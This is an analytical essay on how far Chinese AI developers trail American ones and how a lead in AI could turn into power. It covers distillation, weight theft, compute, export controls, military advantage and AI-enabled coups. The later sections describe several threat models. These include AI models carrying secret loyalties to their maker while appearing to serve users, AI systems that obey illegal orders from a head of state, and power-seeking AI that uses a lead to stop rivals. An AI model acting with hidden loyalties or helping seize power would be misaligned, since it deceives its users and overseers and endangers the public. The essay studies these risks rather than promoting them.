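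Anthropic says that the Chinese companies' advances depend "in significant part" on American models. Others think the dependence is smaller. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that data from leading models gives a student model a good start in reasoning but is far from the main cause of Chinese progress. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert judged that DeepSeek had made negligible use of Claude and that Moonshot and MiniMax had used it much more broadly. He was responding to the February figures, which put DeepSeek at 150,000 exchanges. The September figure, which covers just two weeks, is about 80 times as high.

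Epoch AI guesses that distillation would let a developer with a tenth of a leader's compute narrow the gap severalfold, but not close it. If distillation made the follower's compute four times as effective, the leader's tenfold advantage would shrink to 2.5-fold. The estimate is rough. On one mathematics benchmark, models distilled from R1 did as well as ordinary models with hundreds of times the compute, while on GPQA the saving was only severalfold.

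Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, barred researchers from distilling rivals' models even though this would slow their progress. If the report is accurate, ByteDance's management thought distillation would have helped. Comparing ByteDance with its Chinese rivals can't show how much it would have helped, because the companies also differ in money, chips and data.

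The leaders have since made distillation harder. Anthropic now tries to trace groups of suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them, checks some users' identities, blocks requests that look like harvesting and shows summaries of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text. In October it announced that, in early results, distillers could collect 90 to 99% less data, according to EconoTimes. The filters can also block ordinary customers' harmless requests in up to 0.1% of cases, and some developers had to update their software.

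A follower that struggles to copy one model can switch to another. Anthropic reports that Zhipu gave up trying to copy the cybersecurity skills of Claude Fable and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, because their safeguards were weaker. One leader's defences therefore do little to protect its lead if a rival's similar model is easier to copy. A leader can also keep its best model off the market. Anthropic saw no attempts to copy its restricted Mythos models.

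If the new defences against distillation work, the next few months should give a better idea of how much it matters. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* suggests that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, compared with three to six months in September. But Chinese developers are also losing access to rented chips, so a slowdown alone would not show which change caused it.

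### Stolen weights

A thief who copies a model's weights gets all of the model's abilities, without the losses of distillation. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which can be sent over an ordinary one-gigabit connection in a little over two hours. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Sella Nevo and colleagues, identifies 38 distinct ways to attack a developer's weights, from bribing staff to breaking into the developer's network.

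The leak of Meta's first Llama model shows what outsiders can do with weights alone. Meta gave the model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week someone posted it online. Programmers soon had it running on laptops, and many people fine-tuned it for their own purposes. But the leaked files did not include Meta's training code, its training data or its plans for the next version, and it was Meta that released Llama 2 that July.

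A group that steals an AI model's weights may still be unable to build such a model itself, just as someone who steals a jet engine may be unable to cast its turbine blades. But unlike an engine, weights can be copied, so the thief can run as many copies as it has chips for. It can also remove the model's safeguards, or distil the model into one of its own using the full probabilities and reasoning that paying customers never see. This advantage fades unless the thief can keep improving the model. If the leader's capability doubles every three months, a stolen model that stays the same has a sixteenth of the leader's capability after a year.

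Whether the thief can build the next model depends on how much AI research the stolen one can do. As long as people supply most of the central ideas, the thief still needs a strong research team. If AI systems take over that work, the stolen model will be able to do much of what the team did. In the copying model, the theft would then raise the follower's own growth rate as well as its current level. A thief with a tenth of the leader's chips could run a tenth as many automated researchers, each as good as the leader's were on the day of the theft.

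## How far behind the followers are, and what they lack

The main followers today train their own models with far fewer chips than the leaders have. Most estimates of their lag compare open-weight models, which outsiders can test freely, with the closed models of American companies. Nearly all the best Chinese models are open-weight, so these estimates also roughly measure how far China is behind the United States.

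### Measuring a lag

Analysts can measure a follower's lag backwards or forwards. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, defines the backward-looking lag as how long ago the leader had the ability the follower has now. The forward-looking lag is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. It has to be forecast, so nearly all published figures are for the backward-looking lag.

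Developers release models every few weeks or months, so the measured lag jumps. Suppose a leader releases a model that scores 50 in January and another that scores 60 on 1 July, while a follower releases one that scores 50 on 30 June. The leader first reached 50 in January, so the follower is six months behind. But the leader has nothing better on 30 June, so one could equally say that the follower catches up that day and falls ten points behind the next.

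Analysts start counting the lag at different points. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) counts from the day a closed model first reached the follower's score. Epoch AI counts from the last day on which the best closed model was not clearly better than the follower. To test this, it recalculates the ECI many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It counts an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations.

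That rule favors followers. It gives an average lag of four months for January to May 2026, but the lag is six months if the open model's score has to be higher outright. The average gap in that period was 8 ECI points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11). Epoch AI puts recent progress at 14 points a year, so 8 points take about seven months, which is closer to the six-month estimate.

### From three months to nine

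CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April on nine benchmarks in five fields. It treated models like students and tasks like exam questions. The chance that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI found the abilities and difficulties that best explained all the results, then looked up when American models had reached DeepSeek's level of ability.

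Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only hacking. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports results on 70 short tasks and on simulated attacks, including one with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's measurements of the longest tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days between a closed model reaching a score and an open model matching it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several separate estimates.

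| Published | Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Open-weight models on the ECI since 2023 | 3 months |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields | 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight models on the ECI, January to May | 4 months |
| June 2026 | yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 on a general index | 3.4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at hacking | 4 to 7 months |
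| September 2026 | Mozilla | Length of task completed | 4.4 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Reasoning about furniture assembly from photos | 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 at hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| November 2026 | Tom's Hardware | Chinese models, if access to chips and distillation gets harder | up to 9 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

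Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The 14-month figure comes from May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

### Why the estimates disagree

Even for a single model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, estimates of the lag behind American models range from two to eight months. It matched American models that were about two months old on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report. It matched one released five months earlier on AISI's short hacking tasks, and one released eight months earlier on CAISI's tests.

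CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing any results, and two of them were not public. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97% on competition mathematics problems, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, DeepSeek scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can train a model on public questions, or on very similar ones, which can raise its score more than its ability.

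The same pattern appears across many models. In benchmark results from spring 2026, most of them collected by Epoch AI, open-weight models were four to six months behind on nine public tests and eight to ten months behind on eight private ones. Some of the difference may come from how the private tests are run. To keep the questions from a model's developer, testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can lower the score. That probably doesn't explain the eight-month gap that CAISI found, because CAISI ran DeepSeek's model itself on rented chips and first checked that it could reproduce one of DeepSeek's own results.

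The gap also depends on the task. When Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten the best American models at building web pages, in tests by the evaluator Arena. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it trailed them at cyberattacks. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of AISI's 32-step attack, while the best American models reached between steps 28 and 29. In 41 tests of exploiting flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run arbitrary code, the most serious outcome, while the best American models did in about 20.

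The lag may also be larger on longer tasks. AISI found GLM-5.2 four months behind on short hacking tasks and nearly seven on long simulated attacks, though it had few long attacks and regards them as weaker evidence. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models are generally more robust than open models with similar scores, in ways that benchmarks don't measure. If so, even private tests understate the lag in ordinary work.

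A gap in score is even harder to interpret. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap between the two countries' best models at about 3%, the lowest on record. DeepSeek V4 Pro was also about 3% behind GPT-5.5 in competition mathematics, where both had nearly reached the maximum score. But across all of CAISI's tests, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were more than ten times DeepSeek V4 Pro's.

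A follower can match a fairly recent model and still be well behind the best one. In June, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the general index that yaroslavvb used, level with a model from 3.4 months earlier, while the best closed model scored 60. According to Tom's Hardware, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 on a revised version of that index in late November, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. Raschka's figure of 93 days is compatible with that 18-point gap if the leaders improved a great deal in the last few months.

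Old tests can also make a gap seem to close. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* scores each generation of models on the benchmarks of its own time. By that measure, DeepSeek V3 matched GPT-4o in December 2024, about seven months after GPT-4o came out. But OpenAI had already released its first reasoning model that September, and scores on the older benchmarks were already so near the maximum that they could show little of its improvement.

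None of these comparisons includes unreleased models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the American lead to account for them, because OpenAI and Anthropic often use their best models internally for months, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. The two-month figure is one writer's guess. This is the most serious omission for judging whether a developer is pulling ahead, because the lead would appear first in models that outsiders can't test.

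### Whether the lag has grown

Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag rose from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026, which is a small change because the choice of matching rule alone moves the later figure by two months. AISI found that the lag in hacking shrank. It was between six and ten months for models released from January to September 2025, and between four and seven months in mid-2026. Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months in October fits either a stable lag or a slight increase since the summer.

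The gap in points has varied more. On the ECI, Epoch AI found an average gap of 8 points in the spring, and Mozilla found a gap of 5 on 1 September, after the release of Kimi K3. New American models then moved further ahead.

Mozilla's trends suggest that the lag is shrinking. The length of task that open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. At those rates, open models make as much progress in a year as closed models make in about 17 months, which would cut the lag by about five months a year. This is an extrapolation from a few models, and a single strong release like Kimi K3 can change both trends.

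A lag measured by how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level is slow to show an acceleration. If the leader suddenly speeds up, a follower six months behind spends the next six months passing levels that the leader reached before it sped up. For example, if both gain 14 ECI points a year until the leader alone doubles its pace, the measured lag is still six months half a year later, although the gap has grown from 7 points to 14.

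| Months since the leader doubled its pace | Gap in points | Backward-looking lag | Time the follower needs to reach the leader's present level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 6 months | 6 months |
| 6 | 14 | 6 months | 12 months |
| 12 | 21 | 9 months | 18 months |

The usual measure, the follower's lag in time, doesn't change for half a year, even though the gap in ability has doubled by the end of it. Anthropic's acceleration, as METR measured it, began in late 2025, so a follower about six months behind would have shown no increase in its lag before spring 2026 and only a modest one by December. The published estimates of the lag differ by more than that, so they can neither show nor rule out that faster research has lengthened it.

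### How close the leaders are to one another

An American developer would first have to outpace its American rivals. The table in Epoch AI's May analysis shows how close they were.

| Developer | Best public model on the ECI in late May 2026 | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April | 159.4 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February | 156.6 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April | 156.2 |
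| Meta | Muse Spark | 8 April | 155.1 |
| Moonshot AI (best open-weight model) | Kimi K2.6 | 20 April | 151.6 |

Each score has a margin of error of several points, so the true order may be different. By these scores, Google took first place from OpenAI on 19 February and lost it two weeks later, when OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro. Anthropic's and Meta's April models reached levels that a rival had first passed about two months before.

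The leaders were still close in November. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, notes that Claude Fable 5.2 leads the Artificial Analysis index only at its most expensive setting and ties with its main rivals at 62 one setting lower. In most of OpenAI's own comparisons, its models reach a given score at a much lower price. If the price reflects the compute they use, OpenAI could run more automated researchers on the same chips, even with a slightly lower top score.

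A two-month lag is small by the standards of the last few years. But that lag would make the leader about 1.6 times as capable as the next developer if capability doubled every three months, and four times as capable if it doubled every month. No public result so far shows one American company pulling away from the others. Anthropic's internal acceleration could be an early sign of that, but its rivals also have unreleased models.

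### Compute and money

The best American developers have about 16 times as much AI compute as Chinese developers, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. The figure comes from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank whose work ChinaTalk summarises. The institute calculates that this advantage alone should put the Americans about 13 months ahead, based on how capabilities have grown with compute.

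The growth rates that MacAskill and Moorhouse reported lead to nearly the same answer. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and better methods cut the compute needed threefold, effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year. A developer then needs

ln 16 / ln 13.5 ≈ 1.07 years

to multiply its effective compute by 16, or just under 13 months.

The actual lag is about half of that. The institute attributes the difference, about six and a half months, to distillation. But the calculation counts everything compute doesn't explain as distillation, so if Chinese developers used their chips more efficiently than American ones, that would be counted too. ChinaTalk's writer thinks followers save even more by waiting. A leader pays a high price for new training environments and data, and if a follower can buy the same material a few months later for a tenth of the price, it can spend the rest on something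 else.

A follower can sometimes match an earlier model with far less compute. By Epoch AI's rough estimates, xAI trained Grok 4 with about 5 × 10^26 operations, and Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about 6 × 10^24. Kimi K2.5 came out six and a half months later and scored slightly higher on the ECI with about 1/86 of the compute. This is an extreme case, since xAI may have used its compute inefficiently.

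Copying also takes time. Epoch AI notes that a follower who understood a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it. MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, so they evidently can't copy everything they need.

Estimates of the compute gap depend on what they count. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimates that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025, and that export controls make compute about 60% more expensive for them. If American companies don't pay that markup, Chinese companies bought a little less than a sixth as much compute. This roughly sixfold gap is based on a year of spending by the two whole industries, whereas the figure of 16 describes what leading developers can use.

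Zilan Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that a lack of chips holds Chinese developers back more than a lack of electricity or talent. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but power can't replace missing chips. At the end of 2025 DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff, and Chinese salaries are about an eighth of those at leading American developers. The chip shortage also makes hiring harder, because researchers want enough chips to test their ideas.

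Followers also have less revenue. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, partly because most of them give their best models away. Interconnects expects Chinese open-weight developers to run into funding trouble first, perhaps before the end of 2026, and the effect on their models to appear three to nine months later.

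### Tighter export controls

The United States has required licences to ship Nvidia's H100 chips to China since 2022. Chinese developers got around this by renting chips in other countries. Since 19 November 2026, a new rule has required operators of many overseas data centres to get a licence before providing Chinese companies with more computing power than about 750 H100s supply. Operators that already had such customers have until 17 February 2027, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

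Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents most of its training compute and prefers to rent it abroad. People familiar with the company told Reuters that the time between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all access to overseas compute (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*). In that case, its next flagship, Kimi K4, might not appear until mid-2027. Moonshot is looking for chips to rent in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers.

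Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion weights, in November, but missed that date. One source expects the new rule to delay the model into 2027. The rule took effect only on 19 November, so it can't explain why the model was already late. The same source blamed better defences against distillation for part of the delay. All these accounts come from unnamed people, and the companies did not comment. Zhipu meanwhile released GLM-5.4, which is a quarter of the size, and says a new design lets it perform like a model of two to three trillion weights.

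Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that defences against distillation slow updates to existing models first, while a shortage of rented chips has more effect on the large pretraining runs behind a new flagship. Qian cites an estimate that post-training took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and will take 55% by late 2026. Followers that want to do the same will need many more chips for post-training too, so a chip shortage may come to slow updates as well.

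Chinese chips are the obvious substitute, but each does much less. Tom's Hardware compares Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT with Nvidia's Rubin R200.

| | Ascend 950DT | Rubin R200 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic at low precision (thousand trillion operations a second) | 2 | 35 |
| Memory | 144 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory speed (terabytes a second) | 4 | 19 to 22 |

Matching the computing power of one Nvidia chip would take about 17 Huawei chips, plus the electricity to run them and the cables to connect them. Zhipu and DeepSeek have been adapting their software to Huawei's chips. Paul Triolo, a consultant whom VOA also interviewed, thinks it will become clear in 2027 whether these systems can sustain long training runs. Chan expects the gap with American models to widen in the near term, but thinks the switch to Huawei's chips could later make China less dependent on foreign supplies.

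### What chips are worth when AI does the research

Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than developing one. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Compressed to half a byte each, which is common for large models, the weights take up 1.4 terabytes. Holding them in memory would take 18 H100s, ten Ascend 950DTs or five Rubin R200s, and somewhat more in practice, because the model also needs memory for the text it is working on. A university or a medium-sized company could afford that. The new export rule begins to apply at 750 H100s, which could hold about 40 copies of the model, each serving many users at once.

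A developer that wants AI to do its research has to run a very large number of copies. When people do the research, compute only runs their experiments. When AI does it, compute also supplies the researchers. Suppose research effort is the square root of compute for experiments times research labour,

R = √(C × H)

and a follower has a sixteenth of the leader's compute but as many human researchers. Its research effort is then a quarter of the leader's. If AI takes over the research on both sides, the follower can also run only a sixteenth as many researchers, and its effort falls to a sixteenth. If its models do half as much research per chip as the leader's, it falls to about a twenty-third.

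Not every follower would lose this much. A company with a twentieth of the leader's staff (DeepSeek's size relative to Anthropic) and a sixteenth of its compute already has only about an eighteenth of the leader's research effort by this formula. Automation would make up for its shortage of people, and if its models were as good as the leader's, it would have a sixteenth of the leader's effort, slightly more than before. Research effort also has diminishing returns, so 16 times the effort brings less than 16 times the progress.

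The leaders also use many of their chips to serve paying customers, and could move some of those chips to research if they thought a few months of faster progress were worth the lost revenue. Followers with fewer chips and less income have fewer chips they could move.

### Why there are so few leaders

The group in Hanson's UberTool story starts with a good idea and almost no resources, but today's leaders are few because reaching the frontier costs so much. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading companies in the United States and dozens of strong developers in China, so it evidently costs much less to get within a year of the frontier than to reach it.

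The best-known evidence that entry is cheap is DeepSeek's claim, early in 2025, that it had trained its model for about $6 million. That figure covers only the training run, and a company repeating the work would also have to pay for staff, chips and failed experiments. A small team can avoid most of these costs by downloading an open-weight model, which puts it a few months behind the leaders for the price of a few dozen chips, but overtaking them would be harder.

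A developer with a sixteenth of the leaders' compute would need a secret that made its training 16 times as efficient to match them. This is possible, because the transformer needed only a twenty-ninth of the older design's compute at the largest scale Gundlach and colleagues compared. But a team with a thousandth of the leaders' compute would need several discoveries of that size, and would have to keep them all secret. The group most likely to pull ahead is therefore a company that already has thousands of employees and a huge supply of chips, or the few people who control such a company. Automated research may let the company manage with fewer employees, but it would need at least as many chips.

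## What would turn a technical lead into power

A company or government that pulled ahead in AI would still have to turn better models into control over people, territory or resources. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls a lead a decisive strategic advantage if it is large enough for its holder "to achieve complete world domination", whether or not the holder chooses to.

Very capable AI does not guarantee a small group power over everyone else. Katja Grace points out in *Superintelligence 7* (2014), her notes for a reading group on the book *Superintelligence*, that all the copies of an AI model together could be far more capable than humanity without dominating anyone, because different people might control different copies. This is the case when a developer sells its best model to everybody.

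### How long a lead would have to be

Bostrom judges whether a lead is long enough by comparing it with the length of the takeoff, the time AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In the technology races he looked at, the leading project was usually a few months to a few years ahead of the next. If the takeoff lasted days or weeks, a project with that lead would probably finish before its nearest rival had started. If it lasted decades, many projects would be going through it at once. If it lasted months, either outcome would be possible, because a rival that had already started might still be far behind when the leader finished.

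*The Polarity Problem* compares the same two lengths of time for AI systems that seek power themselves. It adds that the first system to gain enough power would probably use it to stop others from catching up, so a lead would only need to last until the leader could do that.

Christiano disagreed in a reply that Grace published with her notes. He wrote that new technologies usually spread, and that a small group with a better technology still does research more slowly than the rest of the world unless the technology makes up for the group's size. He calculated that a team with a budget of $1 billion would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete everyone else. A developer that spends $100 billion a year would need about a hundredth of that increase, so his objection gets weaker as AI companies grow.

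A reader replied that a project would only have to overpower the world's armies, not outproduce the whole world economy. Christiano answered that after a 1,000-fold increase the team would still be smaller than the world's militaries. He also thought governments were more likely to seize the assets of a dominant company than the company was to seize theirs.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, used historical analogies to argue that one project could gain such an advantage even in a gradual takeoff. He was responding to people who expect rivals of nearly equal strength to form coalitions against any frontrunner. A coalition's chance of stopping the leader depends on whether the leader tries to outgrow its rivals, defeat them by force, or take over its own state first.

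### Outgrowing the rest of the world

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could end up producing nearly all the world's output without attacking anyone. When countries grow at the same exponential rate, their relative sizes stay the same. But if AI and robots could do all the work, a country could use its output to build more AI and robots, which would produce more output. Its growth rate might then rise with the size of its economy. Davidson notes that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth that much.

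In the simplest version, output follows the same curve as capability did under dA/dt = cA². Suppose one bloc of countries starts with 60% of world output and another with 40%, and they neither trade nor copy each other.

| Share of the time to the larger bloc's singular point that has passed | Larger bloc's output | Smaller bloc's output | Larger bloc's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | 40 | 60% |
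| 50% | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 90% | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 99% | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The leader has to start with more than half of world output, alone or with its allies, because otherwise the others could trade among themselves and outgrow it. The United States produces about 25%, and together with its allies it already produces more than half. Davidson notes that Britain's share grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and estimates that a similar gain would take the American share to about 70%.

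The leader would also have to manage without foreign suppliers, such as the Dutch company ASML, whose machines chipmakers need. Davidson imagines a sudden end to trade cutting every country's output to a third of its previous level. A leader with more than half of world output would keep its share, and could recover within a few years if its economy doubled every year. This assumes that losing trade hurts every country equally, which is doubtful for a leader whose growth depends on chips.

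Davidson finds the spread of technology the most convincing objection. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. American AI companies would earn a lot by telling workers in Germany, for example, how to build robots with the machines they already have. Those robots would then build the next generation in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to ban many of its companies' most profitable sales. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest, but only through a large and well-coordinated effort to keep its technology at home.

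A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expected leaks to become rare once AI did the research. With a head start of years, or perhaps months, even a small country could then outgrow everyone else if others did not attack it or cut off its trade. Most governments would do at least one of these if they saw it pulling ahead. Better secrecy also wouldn't help with the German factories, because the leader's own companies would be selling the technology.

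Davidson considers it unlikely but "surprisingly plausible" that a single company could turn a technical lead into power. The company would need a monopoly on the best AI, and then more factories and machines than everyone else combined. Everyone else's are worth about $400 trillion. If the company began with $1 trillion worth and had nine months before a rival caught up, its holdings would have to double every month, reaching $512 trillion. Davidson had estimated that they would at first double about once a year, which would give the company only $1.7 trillion. He later wrote that faster doubling was more plausible, because an intelligence explosion in software would already have produced much better AI.

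A country could make a temporary economic lead permanent by expanding into space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If a country with 90% of world output claimed 90% of the energy that misses the Earth, others could no longer catch up by copying its technology, because they would lack the energy to use it on the same scale.

### Military superiority

A small group could gain power faster through military force than through economic growth, and with a much smaller economy. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* predicts that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, will give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons. The advantage would have to come from something the AI designed or controlled, such as drones, missile defences or cyberattacks.

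Nuclear weapons make it harder to turn a technical lead into power. A country that wanted to dominate a nuclear power would have to prevent almost all retaliation. Suppose the other side has ten missile submarines at sea and the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker destroys all ten only about 60% of the time, and a single surviving submarine can carry dozens of warheads. The attacker would also need to build its weapons in large numbers, and could not fully test the plan before relying on it.

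Cyberattacks need less industry, because the leader can run them on chips it already has. They could also delay a rival's AI project, which would lengthen the lead. But shutting down a country's power grid doesn't give the attacker control of its government, and the country might still be able to launch its missiles.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. For those four years, only the United States had a weapon that could destroy a city, but it did not gain control of the world. In that time, communists took power in Czechoslovakia, and the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin for almost a year.

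The American atomic monopoly was weaker than it sounds. The United States had two bombs at the end of 1945, nine in 1946, 13 in 1947, about 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. Bombers had to carry them past Soviet air defences. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under Hubert Harmon estimated that the planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40% but would not by itself force a surrender. Meanwhile, the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe.

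One reader of Grace's notes thought the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities before the Soviets had an atomic bomb. Another replied that the Soviet Union had survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. American leaders did not attempt such an attack. In 1946 they offered to place atomic energy under international control, on terms that the Soviet government rejected.

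The lead also ended sooner than many American officials had expected. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had given Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied it. But even with the design, the Soviet Union still needed an industry that could find uranium and build reactors.

A lead in AI could be more dangerous than the lead in atomic bombs in three ways. An AI system can help to develop its successor, which a bomb could not do. AI could also be used to earn money, gather intelligence and plan a campaign, while bombs were useful only for destruction or threats. And a developer could keep its best model secret for months, whereas the world learned about the bomb when it was dropped on Hiroshima.

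Other differences make the AI leader's position weaker than that of the United States in 1945. The bomb was already a weapon, while a developer with a better model would still have to get weapons designed, built and deployed. The United States was also a superpower with half the world's factories, and no rival could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Today's leading AI companies have no armies, and several countries have nuclear weapons.

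Four years is far longer than any AI developer's present lead over its closest rivals, but calendar time is a poor measure of a lead if research accelerates. If AI made military research 50 times as fast, one month would bring as much progress as four years used to. Factories would also have to speed up to turn that progress into large numbers of weapons.

The monopoly also suggests that a technical lead may not give power to the people who created it. As Grace remarked, even if the United States had used the monopoly to dominate the world, a small group within the project could hardly have done so. The scientists who built the bomb did not control it, and in 1954 the government took away the security clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos. He could not have used the bomb against the government without aircrews, technicians and soldiers willing to help.

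### Taking over a state from within

AI might remove the need for such helpers. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize a state, including an established democracy. It assumes AI systems that surpass the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. The plotters would need to be stronger than the people in their own country who tried to stop them, but not stronger than the rest of the world.

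Even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse an order or report it. In 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to fire the prosecutor investigating him. The attorney general and his deputy refused and left office. The next official in line carried out the order, but the public outcry contributed to Nixon's resignation the following year.

Suppose a coup needs 100 officers, and each has an independent 5% chance of refusing and exposing it. The chance that all of them go along is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. If 100 copies of one AI model hold those posts instead, they will probably all behave alike, so a 5% chance that the model refuses leaves a 95% chance that all of them go along. Real officers influence one another, so the figure for people is too low, but the difference would still be large. This uniformity can also protect the public, because if the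 model reliably refuses to help with a coup, all 100 copies will refuse.

Whether a technical lead turns into power depends largely on whose orders the AI follows. Davidson and colleagues describe a military that hurries to replace soldiers with robots during a crisis. The robots have to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody has specified what they should do when the two conflict, so in some cases they will carry out an illegal order. A president could also fill government offices with AI systems that put the president's instructions first.

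A model could also have a secret loyalty, meaning that it would appear to serve its users while working for someone else, such as the head of the company that made it. Inserting one today would take a lot of technical work, and colleagues would probably notice. If AI systems did the company's research, its chief executive could tell them to build the loyalty into the next model. That model would help build it into its successor, and so on, and an army or ministry could eventually buy one of these later models. Outside inspectors might miss the loyalty if their own AI was weaker than the company's or if the company did not show them the training data.

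The third danger Davidson and colleagues describe is that only a few people would have access to the best AI. Developers may never release the models that are best at hacking or weapons design, and staff would lose access if AI replaced them. The researchers cite a forecast that gives a 40% chance that better software alone would bring three years of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after AI takes over AI research. Three years separated GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent page, from ChatGPT. In that case, a rival four months behind would have no comparable AI to check what the leader was doing. The forecast comes from Davidson's own modelling and relies on the same uncertain inputs as Forethought's other estimates of an intelligence explosion.

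The interview *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025) describes several ways to take over. Plotters could turn the existing army's AI systems against the government, or a private group could build its own armed force. An elected leader could use AI to dismantle courts and other checks step by step, which might not require robot soldiers. Controlling a small part of the army can be enough, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units stayed out of the fighting.

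All of this requires more capable AI than exists today, and taking control of an army's robots also requires an army that has many of them. It could all happen without a single dominant developer, though having several developers would make it easier for outsiders to compare models and discover a secret loyalty.

A coup could also make it easier to dominate other countries. Forethought's analysis found that the leading country would need unusually strong coordination to keep its technology from spreading. A group that had seized the state and staffed it with obedient AI could stop companies from selling abroad, even if that made the country poorer.

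### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail a scenario in which a short lead grows. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, starts three to nine months ahead of its competitors. In early 2026 AI makes its algorithmic progress 50% faster, and by January 2027 three times as fast. In February China steals the weights of OpenBrain's best model. By August AI multiplies OpenBrain's progress by 25 and that of its Chinese rival, DeepCent, by 10. DeepCent is two months behind, but at OpenBrain's pace two months of progress equal 50 months of unaided human research. By September OpenBrain's multiplier is 50, and two months of progress equal more than eight years of unaided research.

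The early part of AI 2027 is close to what has happened. The scenario assumes that better algorithms account for about half of AI progress, so when OpenBrain's AI can double the pace of algorithmic progress, just before January 2027, overall progress becomes about 1.5 times as fast. METR's estimates for Anthropic in autumn 2026 imply that AI had made the company's progress about 1.7 times as fast. The jump from there to 25 or 50 times within a year is a forecast that depends on disputed estimates of how far research can speed up without more chips.

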